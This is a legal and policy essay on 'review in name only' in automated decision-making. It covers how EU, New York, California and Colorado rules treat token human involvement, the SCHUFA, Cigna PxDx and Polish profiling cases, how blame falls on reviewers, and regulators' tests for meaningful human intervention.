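The Wiesbaden court saw that OQ might be unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had produced her score but said it didn't owe her an explanation because it had made no decision. The lender, which had made the decision, could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

OQ's case depended on whether the score was a "decision", a word the GDPR does not define. The Court of Justice of the European Union read the word broadly, relying partly on a recital under which a decision "may include a measure", and held that it could include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

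The Court treated the score itself as an automated decision because the third party that received it "draws strongly" on it. On this reasoning, the decision comes before a bank employee reads the score and signs the refusal, so the employee's involvement does not change whether the scoring was solely automated. The Court said it wanted to prevent circumvention. If the score were only a preparatory act, the agency's work would escape Article 22 even though it largely settled the outcome.

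Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies. The Court also described the article as a prohibition in principle that individuals do not have to invoke, which largely settles the older dispute over whether it is a prohibition or only a right. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German legal provision on scoring could authorise what SCHUFA did, and noted that court's serious doubts.

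#### How strong is "strongly"?

The judgment sets no threshold for how much a decision must depend on the score. It uses "draws strongly", "a determining role" and "in almost all cases" interchangeably, and on the facts from Wiesbaden they did describe the same thing. A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores is clearly covered. The answer is much less clear if the bank refuses 70% of them, or if the score is one of five factors and changes the outcome only in close cases.

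Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, observed that it was clearer that SCHUFA scores were automated than that they could count as decisions, and that the Court relied on the referring court's description to settle the second question. Another national court could hear evidence that lenders rely less heavily on the scores and reach a different result without contradicting the judgment.

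A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence that loan officers relied on the score. An officer who never saw it might refuse nearly all the same people because of their payslips and unpaid bills. To tell the difference, a court would want to know what officers did when the score and the file disagreed, but few lenders will have kept records that show this.

The scoring company may send the same score to two banks, one that follows it almost automatically and another that treats it as background. On the Court's reasoning, the score is a decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second, so whether the company complies with Article 22 can depend on how its customers behave. The company could ask banks by contract not to rely strongly on the score, but such a clause would do little if they kept refusing almost everyone with a low one.

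The judgment's reach beyond credit agencies is also uncertain. The Court's concern about circumvention arose in a situation with three parties: the agency, the bank and the consumer. An employer that runs ranking software on its own applicants has no separate agency to which it could shift the decision. The ranking is arguably still a decision, since the broad reading of that word does not depend on who runs the software. But the employer could answer that its own rejections can already be assessed under Article 22, so there is no gap to close.

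This matters mainly for the 15 applicants whose applications the recruiter read and turned down, because no person took part in rejecting the 480 unread applicants. If the recruiter simply chose the highest-ranked applicants, those 15 could cite SCHUFA to argue that the software had already decided.

### Under the AI Act, adding a person changes little

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including recruitment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under one of those uses. Human involvement cannot change the purpose, so it has no effect on that part of the classification.

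The AI Act reverses the incentive in Article 22 of the GDPR, because it applies first and then requires human oversight. A software company gains nothing by writing in its manual that a recruiter must confirm every result, and the draft says expressly that a provider can't exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement.

In one of the draft's examples, which is close to the hiring case, a tool compares CVs with a job description and produces scores, labels such as "high fit" and lists such as the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters are free to review, override or supplement its recommendations, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Another example is a background-check system that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. Human review is formally part of that process, but according to the draft, the labels heavily influence who advances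 in practice.

The threshold here is lower than in SCHUFA. A system that evaluates candidates meets it if it "appreciably influences" the decision, for instance by ranking some applicants above others, even if it does not determine who gets the job. A vendor would find it hard to sell a ranking tool while claiming that its rankings have no appreciable influence on decisions.

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. It appears not to have published them by early December, so the wording may still change. The guidelines will not be binding, but the authorities that enforce the Act are likely to use them as a starting point, and a company that classifies its system differently will need good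 reasons.

### Where human assessment still matters: Article 6(3)

A provider can still take some systems out of the high-risk category. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system used in one of the Annex III areas if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider has to show that at least one of four conditions applies. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
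- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless there is proper human review;
- perform a task that merely prepares for an assessment.

Under these conditions, human work matters mostly because of when it happens and what it leaves for the system to do. The second condition requires a person to have finished the work before the system is used on it. A system that flags contradictions in a finished report may qualify. A system that proposes a substantially different answer no longer "improves" the human's work. In the European Commission's reading, the changes also must not alter anyone's rights or legal or economic position.

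The third condition is the only one that depends directly on the quality of later human review. Suppose officials have decided a batch of benefit claims, and a system then flags one decision as different from past decisions in similar cases. An official may reopen the file. This review counts as "proper" only if it is meaningful and comprehensive, and the official considers both the system's output and what the first official considered. The system must also explain the discrepancy. A person who automatically reversed every flagged decision would not satisfy the condition.

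A task counts as procedural or preparatory if it organises information without judging it. Software may convert scanned visa documents into text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. If it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it is evaluating them, and the task is no longer narrowly procedural. A tool can give an official the relevant legal provisions, but if it recommends an outcome for the case, it is no longer preparing the assessment. In recruitment, the draft exempts software that schedules interviews, checks whether an applicant's professional licence is genuine, or puts CVs into a searchable database.

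The hiring software fails these conditions because it ranks people. Even if it met the conditions, it would not be exempt, because Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work or their reliability. Software that ranks 500 people by how well they are likely to do a job clearly profiles them, however carefully the recruiter reads its output.

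A vendor might try to split the system into one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that sorts the results. The draft treats these modules as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It treats AI agents that work together through linked actions the same way.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies, which is an obvious weakness. But it must document its reasons before it sells the system, and it must register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can check the classification and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. An employer that adds a token recruiter to its process to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have to register this publicly, so a regulator has much less information to work with.

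### New York City: how much weight did the score have?

American legislators have mostly avoided the bare word "solely", but New York City's Local Law 144 shows that a broader phrase may not be enough. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making, a phrase that seems broad enough to include almost any ranking software.

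The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then defined the phrase narrowly in its rules. A score or ranking counts if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a human's. An employer that gives the ranking the same weight as experience and education can therefore say the law doesn't cover its tool. Only the employer can know what weight it gave the ranking, and even its recruiters might not be able to put a number on it.

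*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The study could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that a human had enough say to keep their tools outside the law. The title refers to the fact that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit means a violation or an exemption.

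In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's inspectors had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. This is mainly a finding about enforcement, but enforcement is harder when a definition depends on the employer's private weighting.

### California: two laws and three tests

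The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions come closer to Article 22. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and they define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then give notice before using it, explain on request how it worked in a person's case, and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies.

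Human review can still put a decision outside the regulations, but the agency says the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who confirms 480 rejections at five seconds each fails at least the second requirement. The regulations don't set a minimum review time, though, so a business might still argue that 60 seconds is enough.

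California's legislature took a different approach for people who already have a job with SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) page has the full text. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as an updated version of SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025.

Under SB 947, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human checked the result.

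The second level removes much of the incentive to add a token human. Under a law that says only "solely", a manager's signature might end the employer's duties. Under SB 947, the signature replaces a ban with a set of duties, which apply if the employer relied primarily on the system. The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". "Primarily" could mean that the system supplied more than half of the reasons, the most important reason, or the reason without which the employee would have kept the job.

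But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is considerably better than New York's approach, where outsiders have to guess. An employer that keeps no record of the manager's reasoning will struggle to prove that the manager did most of the deciding.

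The corroboration rule has its own weakness, which is that the reviewer may use the data that produced the system's output, as well as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If a faulty warehouse scanner records a worker as idle for two hours and the system recommends dismissal, a reviewer who opens the scanner log will find the same two idle hours and could regard the recommendation as corroborated. The law forbids the use of output that the reviewer notices is inaccurate, but it does not require the reviewer to consult a source that could reveal the inaccuracy.

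The legislature also reduced what employees can see. An earlier version of the bill entitled workers to a copy of the most recent 12 months of their own data that the system had primarily used, as the versions on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) page show. The final law gives them a "meaningful, objective description" of that data. The warehouse worker might have spotted the two missing hours in the raw log but might not spot them in a description.

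### Colorado presumes that the output mattered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* goes furthest in keeping decisions covered when a human is involved. It applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, in ways that include "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". A recruiter who makes the final choice from a ranked list is therefore still using covered technology.

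Like the AI Act, the law has exemptions for clerical work. It does not cover a tool that only summarises, organises or presents information for a person, provided the tool produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. An employer could use software to put 500 CVs into the same format without taking on the law's duties, but would take them on by using it to rank the CVs by merit.

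Those duties begin with a notice before the decision. If the result is adverse, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The applicant can ask to correct inaccurate data and can ask for meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Colorado therefore uses human review as a remedy for people the law already covers. But an employer with thousands of rejected applicants might well argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

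Somebody still has to establish that a score influenced a decision, and the recruiter may not know whether it did. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August that address this problem. According to the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026), certain facts would lead the state to presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer could try to rebut that presumption by showing that the human judgment was independent.

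The draft offered two versions of this test and asked the public which to adopt, if either. The versions differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut and which factors would count as evidence of independence. One factor was whether the decision-maker had the authority to make or change the decision based on their own review and analysis. Byte Back thought the second version would make it easier for companies, given how they work today, to show that their technology fell outside the law.

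If an employer can rebut the presumption with a job description that gives the recruiter authority, employers will have one ready and little will change. If the employer must show that recruiters regularly depart from the ranking for reasons found in the applications, a token reviewer will not help. The law firm Ogletree Deakins listed the "materially influence" threshold among the open points with the greatest consequences for employers. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, a revised draft was due by 23 September and a hearing on 26 October. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

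### The hiring case under each rule

The table assumes that the employer is large enough and the job is in the right place for each rule to apply, and that the rules with later start dates are already in force.

| Rule | The 480 applicants nobody read | The 20 the recruiter read | What the employer must do if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered. No person took part in the rejections | Outside if the recruiter's involvement was meaningful. Open to argument after SCHUFA if the recruiter mostly followed the ranking | Find an exception, provide its safeguards and explain the logic |
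| AI Act, on the Commission's draft reading | Covered. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, and profiling rules out an exemption | Covered in the same way | Use the system with trained human oversight and monitoring. The provider must design it for oversight |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Covered if rank alone decided who was read | The same tool needs an audit, whoever reads the results | Have a recent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates |
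| California privacy regulations | Covered. There was no human involvement | Outside if the recruiter understood the ranking, reviewed other relevant information and could depart from it | Give notice, explain on request and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies |
| California SB 947 | Not covered, because it does not apply to hiring | Not covered | Nothing for hiring. Corroboration and notice would apply if the employer relied primarily on software to dismiss someone |
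| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered. The ranking determined who was rejected unread | Very likely covered, because the ranking put them in front of the recruiter | Give notice, explain adverse results, allow corrections and offer human review where commercially reasonable |

Suppose the employer adds the 40-minute step, and the recruiter confirms each of the 480 rejections from a list that shows only names and ranks. This changes nothing in Colorado or under the AI Act, because the software still ranked the applicants. In New York, the employer might claim that the recruiter weighed other criteria, but the list doesn't contain any.

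The step should also fail under the GDPR and California's privacy regulations, because the recruiter had no information on which to disagree. But the employer can now produce a log of 480 human confirmations, and a regulator has to investigate how those confirmations were made. If the employer also displays each CV beside the rank, the log looks more convincing, even if the recruiter still spends five seconds on each person.

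## Review in name only, and who is blamed for it

Nominal review is a step that exists on paper or on screen but has little or no chance of changing the result. An employer that has a recruiter confirm 480 rejections from a list of names and ranks knows that its review is nominal. Other organisations start with a check that works and end up with nominal review a few years later, without anyone having decided on it.

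### How a working check wears away

A hypothetical firm screens tenants for landlords. Together, its ten reviewers check 700 software recommendations a day, spending six minutes on each. Business grows by 5% a month, but the firm hires no more reviewers. After two years, they face about 2,260 recommendations a day and have less than two minutes for each. After three years, they have about one minute for each, though nobody has told them to stop reading the files.

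The reviewers' manager sees the backlog every morning but rarely hears about wrongly rejected tenants, because most of them rent somewhere else. So the manager sets a daily target for closed files. Disagreeing with the software takes four minutes longer than agreeing, because the reviewer has to write a reason and perhaps phone a previous landlord. At the two-year volume, a reviewer who disagrees ten times a day loses 40 minutes, enough time for about 21 other files, and looks like the slowest person on the team.

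The firm also logs every override, with good reason, since a reviewer could use this power to favour a friend or keep out foreigners. But if supervisors ask about overrides and never about approvals, reviewers learn that approving is safer. They can blame the software if a recommendation they approved turns out to be wrong, but they alone take the blame for a mistaken override.

After a while, reviewers almost never override the software. The manager can then cite the low override rate as proof that the software is accurate and the team needs no more people.

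Reviewers may also take shortcuts. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. McClune attributes their use of AI to the volume of work, which is plausible, though boredom or low pay might explain it just as well.

### Cigna: 300,000 denials in two months

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that this director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

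The denials came through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed tests and treatments alongside the diagnoses for which it would pay for them. Software compared incoming claims with the list and sent the mismatches to medical directors, who signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

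Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the volume alone left little time for careful reading. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in those two months, according to an internal scorecard. Working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the director would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

PxDx made financial sense for Cigna because it made small claims cheap to deny. In a conventional review, a nurse screens the claim before a medical director decides, and processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the claims were worth no more than that, so Cigna had often paid them. In 2014, officials estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead the company to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test.

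Patients could appeal, but in one document Cigna estimated that only 5% would. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without further review. Van Terheyden did appeal, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

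#### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so a denial never stops a patient from receiving care. On a page of "key facts", Cigna added that a clinic can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, which quickly fixes a coding error but is less obviously a remedy for a patient whose doctor chose the right code.

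Cigna's fullest defence is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases. Its lawyers said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They argued that experts had already done the medical thinking when they wrote the policy, so a doctor needed only to confirm that the claim didn't meet it.

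This argument is better than it may sound. If a policy says that insurers should pay for a test only in patients with diabetes, and the claim doesn't list that diagnosis, a doctor can see the mismatch without opening the patient's file. But without the file, the doctor can't tell whether the patient had an unusual reason for the test, and a plan that promises a doctor's judgment on medical necessity seems to promise that the doctor will consider such reasons.

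#### Where the litigation stands

Cigna members sued the insurer in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that it kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, holding that a plan that requires a medical director to decide does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

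California law also lets only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that at 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. Because this was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, the judge had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The judge interpreted what the promise of a doctor's decision means, but the court has made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked.

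The plaintiffs also lost several claims. Three of the six could not pursue their claims about PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that the company had not used it on their cases, and they had no evidence to the contrary. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, so a patient may be entitled to a doctor's decision but not to the money. The surviving claims were that Cigna had breached its duties as a plan administrator and broken California's unfair competition law.

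By August 2026, two of the original plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request class action status and Cigna until January 2027 to respond. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and lawyers in the two cases are sharing witnesses.

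### Poland: one change in 170

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor at the local labour office interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which combined them with data such as age and length of unemployment. The software added up points and assigned a profile, which determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, rated furthest from finding work, qualified for very little.

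Counsellors could change the result, but did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Counsellors lacked time to think about each result, feared trouble with their supervisors if they departed from it, and tended to regard the computer as objective.

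The ministry had presented the software as a tool to help counsellors decide, but they rejected its advice only about once in 170 cases, so in practice its output was the decision. That rate does not prove that the other 99.42% of profiles were wrong, or that counsellors accepted all of them passively. Counsellors asked the questions and entered the answers, so they could also influence the outcome beforehand without any recorded change.

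Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal, which held in June 2018 that parliament had to specify in a statute what personal data the system could use. The government had left this to a ministerial regulation. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019 because of the ruling, so nobody had to decide whether a counsellor who almost never disagreed with the system was a real safeguard.

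PxDx matched codes against a list and the Polish software added up points, so neither was as opaque as a large language model. They are still relevant to AI because the obstacles to careful review were time, cost and the fear of standing out, which remain when the software is more sophisticated. If doctors took only seconds to approve denials based on a lookup list, there is little reason to expect them to look harder at a model that gives a fluent explanation for each denial. An outside expert can also read a simple system's whole list once and object to particular entries, which a complex system doesn't allow.

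### Telling design from drift

The tenant-screening firm drifted into nominal review. An organisation can also design a review step to be nominal from the start, usually because a law or contract requires a human reviewer and the organisation doesn't want to pay for one.

Much of what ProPublica found suggests that the lack of review at Cigna was deliberate. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that manual review would have required hiring many more medical directors. The savings estimates and expected appeal rate suggest that the company had worked out the consequences. But a former official who helped conceive the program said that colleagues thought it might be in a legal grey zone and sent it to the legal department, which approved it. Those who sought that approval may well have believed the program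 was lawful. Cigna's own account is that the process was a quick review suited to simple claims, not a result of drift or gaming.

The Polish case looks more like drift, though the ministry still deserves some criticism because it gave counsellors the power to disagree without the time or protection they needed to use it.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a review became a formality over time or was set up as one, because a log of approvals looks the same either way. The organisation's older records are more useful. If the time per case fell gradually as volume grew, the review probably drifted. If it was two seconds in the first week, someone must have known that nobody would be reading. The best single document is probably the staffing plan from before the launch. A plan that allows six minutes per case shows that the organisation once intended a real check, while one that makes no allowance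 for disagreements shows that it never did.

Investigators would also want to know what managers did once they found out. A reviewer may have told a supervisor in writing that the workload made proper checking impossible, and the supervisor may have lowered the target, done nothing, or moved the reviewer to another team. A firm that ignores such a warning for two years can no longer call the failure an accident, even though it did not plan it.

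Article 83 of the GDPR requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent when they set a fine. The difference hardly matters to a person refused a flat, and it doesn't decide whether Article 22 applies.

### The person closest to the failure

When a nominal review lets a serious error through, the reviewer's name is on the file, and the reviewer may be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

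One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators then made mistakes, and much of the early blame fell on them, though the instruments had misled them. Elish found a similar pattern in the coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and confused pilots had to take over.

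In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people do little more than rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. His examples were self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger data, and content moderation on social media. He argued that legal rules tend to treat a decision as either human or automated, and that the person whose presence makes it count as human becomes responsible for something they did not control. He proposed judging human involvement by criteria such as people's time, qualifications, access to information and authority to change the outcome.

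Elish focuses mainly on the operator who gets the blame. Wagner also considers the people affected, who lose their legal protection against automated decisions. In the hiring case, the recruiter who confirms 480 rejections could get the blame, and the applicants could lose that protection.

According to the labour law scholar Antonio Aloisi, as reported by Guillaud (2026) in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, organisations also like this arrangement because a human overseer is convenient for auditors, who can tick a box for "present" far more easily than they can establish that a system doesn't discriminate. One person then bears the risks created by the system's design or the decision to use it, often without the information, training or authority to deal with them. Aloisi gives a mild example from a flight of his that the airline's software had oversold. The gate staff could do nothing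 for the stranded passengers except give the two free seats to the first two people on the list.

### Who must counter automation bias

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) shows that the Act only partly settles who is responsible when reviewers rely too heavily on a system. Article 14(4)(b) names this tendency, automation bias, and providers have the duty to help overseers remain aware of it. But the bias occurs at the deployer's premises, and many of its causes are there too, including workload, fatigue, training and the social environment. The provider controls the screen and the instructions but can't reduce a tired reviewer's workload.

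Article 26(2), which sets the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it should be read together with Article 14, so that the competence, training and support a deployer must provide include whatever helps overseers stay aware of the bias, to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. They call this reading plausible, which seems right, because it would be odd for the legislature to single out one psychological bias and then let the reviewer's employer ignore it.

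Providers may treat the duty as one of notification and put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a warning that changes nothing does not make oversight effective. A notice could even make the reviewer's position worse. If the tenant-screening firm shows its staff a training slide on automation bias and then gives them one minute per file, it can later say that it warned them.

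A provider could also overcorrect by designing a screen that keeps prompting staff to doubt the system's results. Staff would then reject some good recommendations, which would hurt the deployer and leave some of the people affected worse off. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's exclusive focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep decisions with people.

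Even on their reading, a breach would be hard to prove. One bad approval doesn't establish bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Experiments that recreate a workplace are expensive. They expect authorities to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the records, including the time stamp on each decision. A string of approvals two seconds apart would be evidence of bias.

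An expert may also be unable to say what the reviewer should have decided. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, a provider of hiring software says that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and, by the provider's measure, the reviewer should step in. But with so few candidates, the employer may reasonably consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law does not adopt the provider's threshold. If the reviewer accepts the result, the decision could reflect either bias towards the machine or sound judgment.

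### Does the blame really fall on the reviewer?

Regulatory duties fall mostly on the organisation that uses the AI system, not on the employee who reviews its output. Article 26 of the AI Act binds the deployer. An employee uses the system under the employer's authority, so the employer is the deployer and would face the penalty. The exception is someone who works alone, such as a self-employed recruiter who buys a ranking tool and checks its results personally, because that person is both deployer and overseer. The GDPR likewise puts its duties on the controller, and when Amsterdam's court of appeal found Uber's human involvement in dismissing drivers largely symbolic, it ruled against the company.

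An employee disciplined for missing an error in a ten-second check can also cite Article 26(2), since the discipline draws attention to the employer's own possible failure to provide the necessary support. But the article doesn't give reviewers a right to refuse an impossible workload or a claim against the employer. Article 87 of the Act may be more useful in practice, because it extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements. A reviewer who reports through the proper channels that nobody can do the job as described has some protection against retaliation.

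Employment law usually keeps the financial loss away from the reviewer as well. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for harm its employees cause in the course of their work. German courts limit what the employer can recover from the employee. An employee who was only slightly negligent normally pays nothing, and one who was moderately negligent pays a share. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. In the Cigna case, the named defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed the denials.

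The reviewer is more exposed to consequences from employers, licensing boards and the press. An employer can hold a missed error against someone in a performance review, and in much of the United States it can dismiss them without having to prove a good reason. A licensing board may be able to act against the reviewer personally. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve an operation. The press can also name individual reviewers, as ProPublica did when it identified three of Cigna's medical directors and reported how many claims each had handled.

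Prosecutors can also charge an individual and not the company. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

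That case fits Elish's theory only in part, because Vasquez could have watched the road, whereas a doctor with 121,000 claims to sign could not have read them all. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and having no adequate way to deal with complacency.

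Reviewers do take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, but this threatens their careers, licences and reputations more than it exposes them to fines or damages. A reviewer with an impossible workload would do well to object in writing early, because otherwise the approval log will show only that they agreed.

### What a weak reviewer is still good for

There is a case for keeping nominal review rather than abolishing it and admitting that the machine decides. Van Terheyden became suspicious because a doctor had signed a vaguely worded letter. Journalists could calculate how fast Cigna's doctors worked because the company kept a monthly count for each of them. The plaintiffs' lawyers have since questioned several Cigna witnesses under oath. A person who takes part in a process, even badly, can be asked about it later and may decide to talk, as two of Cigna's former doctors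 did when they told reporters that the system was unfair to patients.

Weak reviewers also catch some errors. If Polish counsellors were right whenever they changed a profile, changing 0.58% of profiles meant better-suited help for 5,800 people in every million. For a simple system, a person at the end of the process may be enough. Guillaud cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's example of an automatic gate, where an attendant who can let people through when it jams is a reasonable safeguard.

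These benefits are real but smaller than they look. A doctor who signed tens of thousands of denials a month can explain the procedure but is unlikely to remember any particular patient. Software can keep the record without a person, often more accurately. Hurried reviewers occasionally catch errors, but they also change some correct decisions. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask whether a human's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. They also warn that trusting a process because a human takes part in it can entrench bad practice and lead people to overlook well-designed automation that would do better.

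Whether a hurried reviewer helps the people affected depends largely on what the organisation gains by employing one. The tenant-screening firm's ten reviewers add a little protection if the firm still treats its decisions as automated and offers applicants a proper second look. If the firm uses the reviewers' approvals to avoid Article 22, applicants may lose that second look and be left with a reviewer who had one minute to read their file.

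## How regulators test whether review is real

The tenant-screening firm's log lists a reviewer's name and a time beside every decision. To find out whether those reviewers could have changed a decision, a regulator has to ask what they could see, how long they had and what happened when they disagreed. Several authorities have published such questions, most of them for organisations to ask themselves, but an inspector could use them too.

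### The Dutch authority's questions

One of the most detailed lists of questions comes from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) went out for consultation in March, and a final version followed in July. It addresses how much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer solely automated under Article 22(1) of the GDPR. The authority says the draft is not a checklist, since some questions won't suit some processes. The draft has four parts: the human, technology and design, process, and governance.

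The first part covers whether reviewers have, or can get, more information than the algorithm, and whether they could make the decision without it. In one of the authority's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the employee was at the dentist. If reviewers have no discretion to judge whether other facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated.

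Reviewers also need a general idea of how the algorithm reaches its results. The authority accepts that evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the decision itself, and that one person may be unable to do both. It suggests that the people who decide cases work with colleagues who understand the software. That is sensible, but it raises staffing costs in a process that is usually meant to reduce them.

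The part on technology covers how the screen affects the reviewer's judgment. A risk score in red suggests fraud before the reviewer has read anything, and a score of 0.5 means little to someone who doesn't know what other people scored. The authority also wants to know what reviewers see first, because people tend to stick with the first information they get.

In the part on process, the authority asks about time and workload:

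- How much time do reviewers usually have to assess a result?
- How does that relate to the nature of the decision?
- How many assessments does each reviewer make on an average day?
- Is there a minimum number they have to make?

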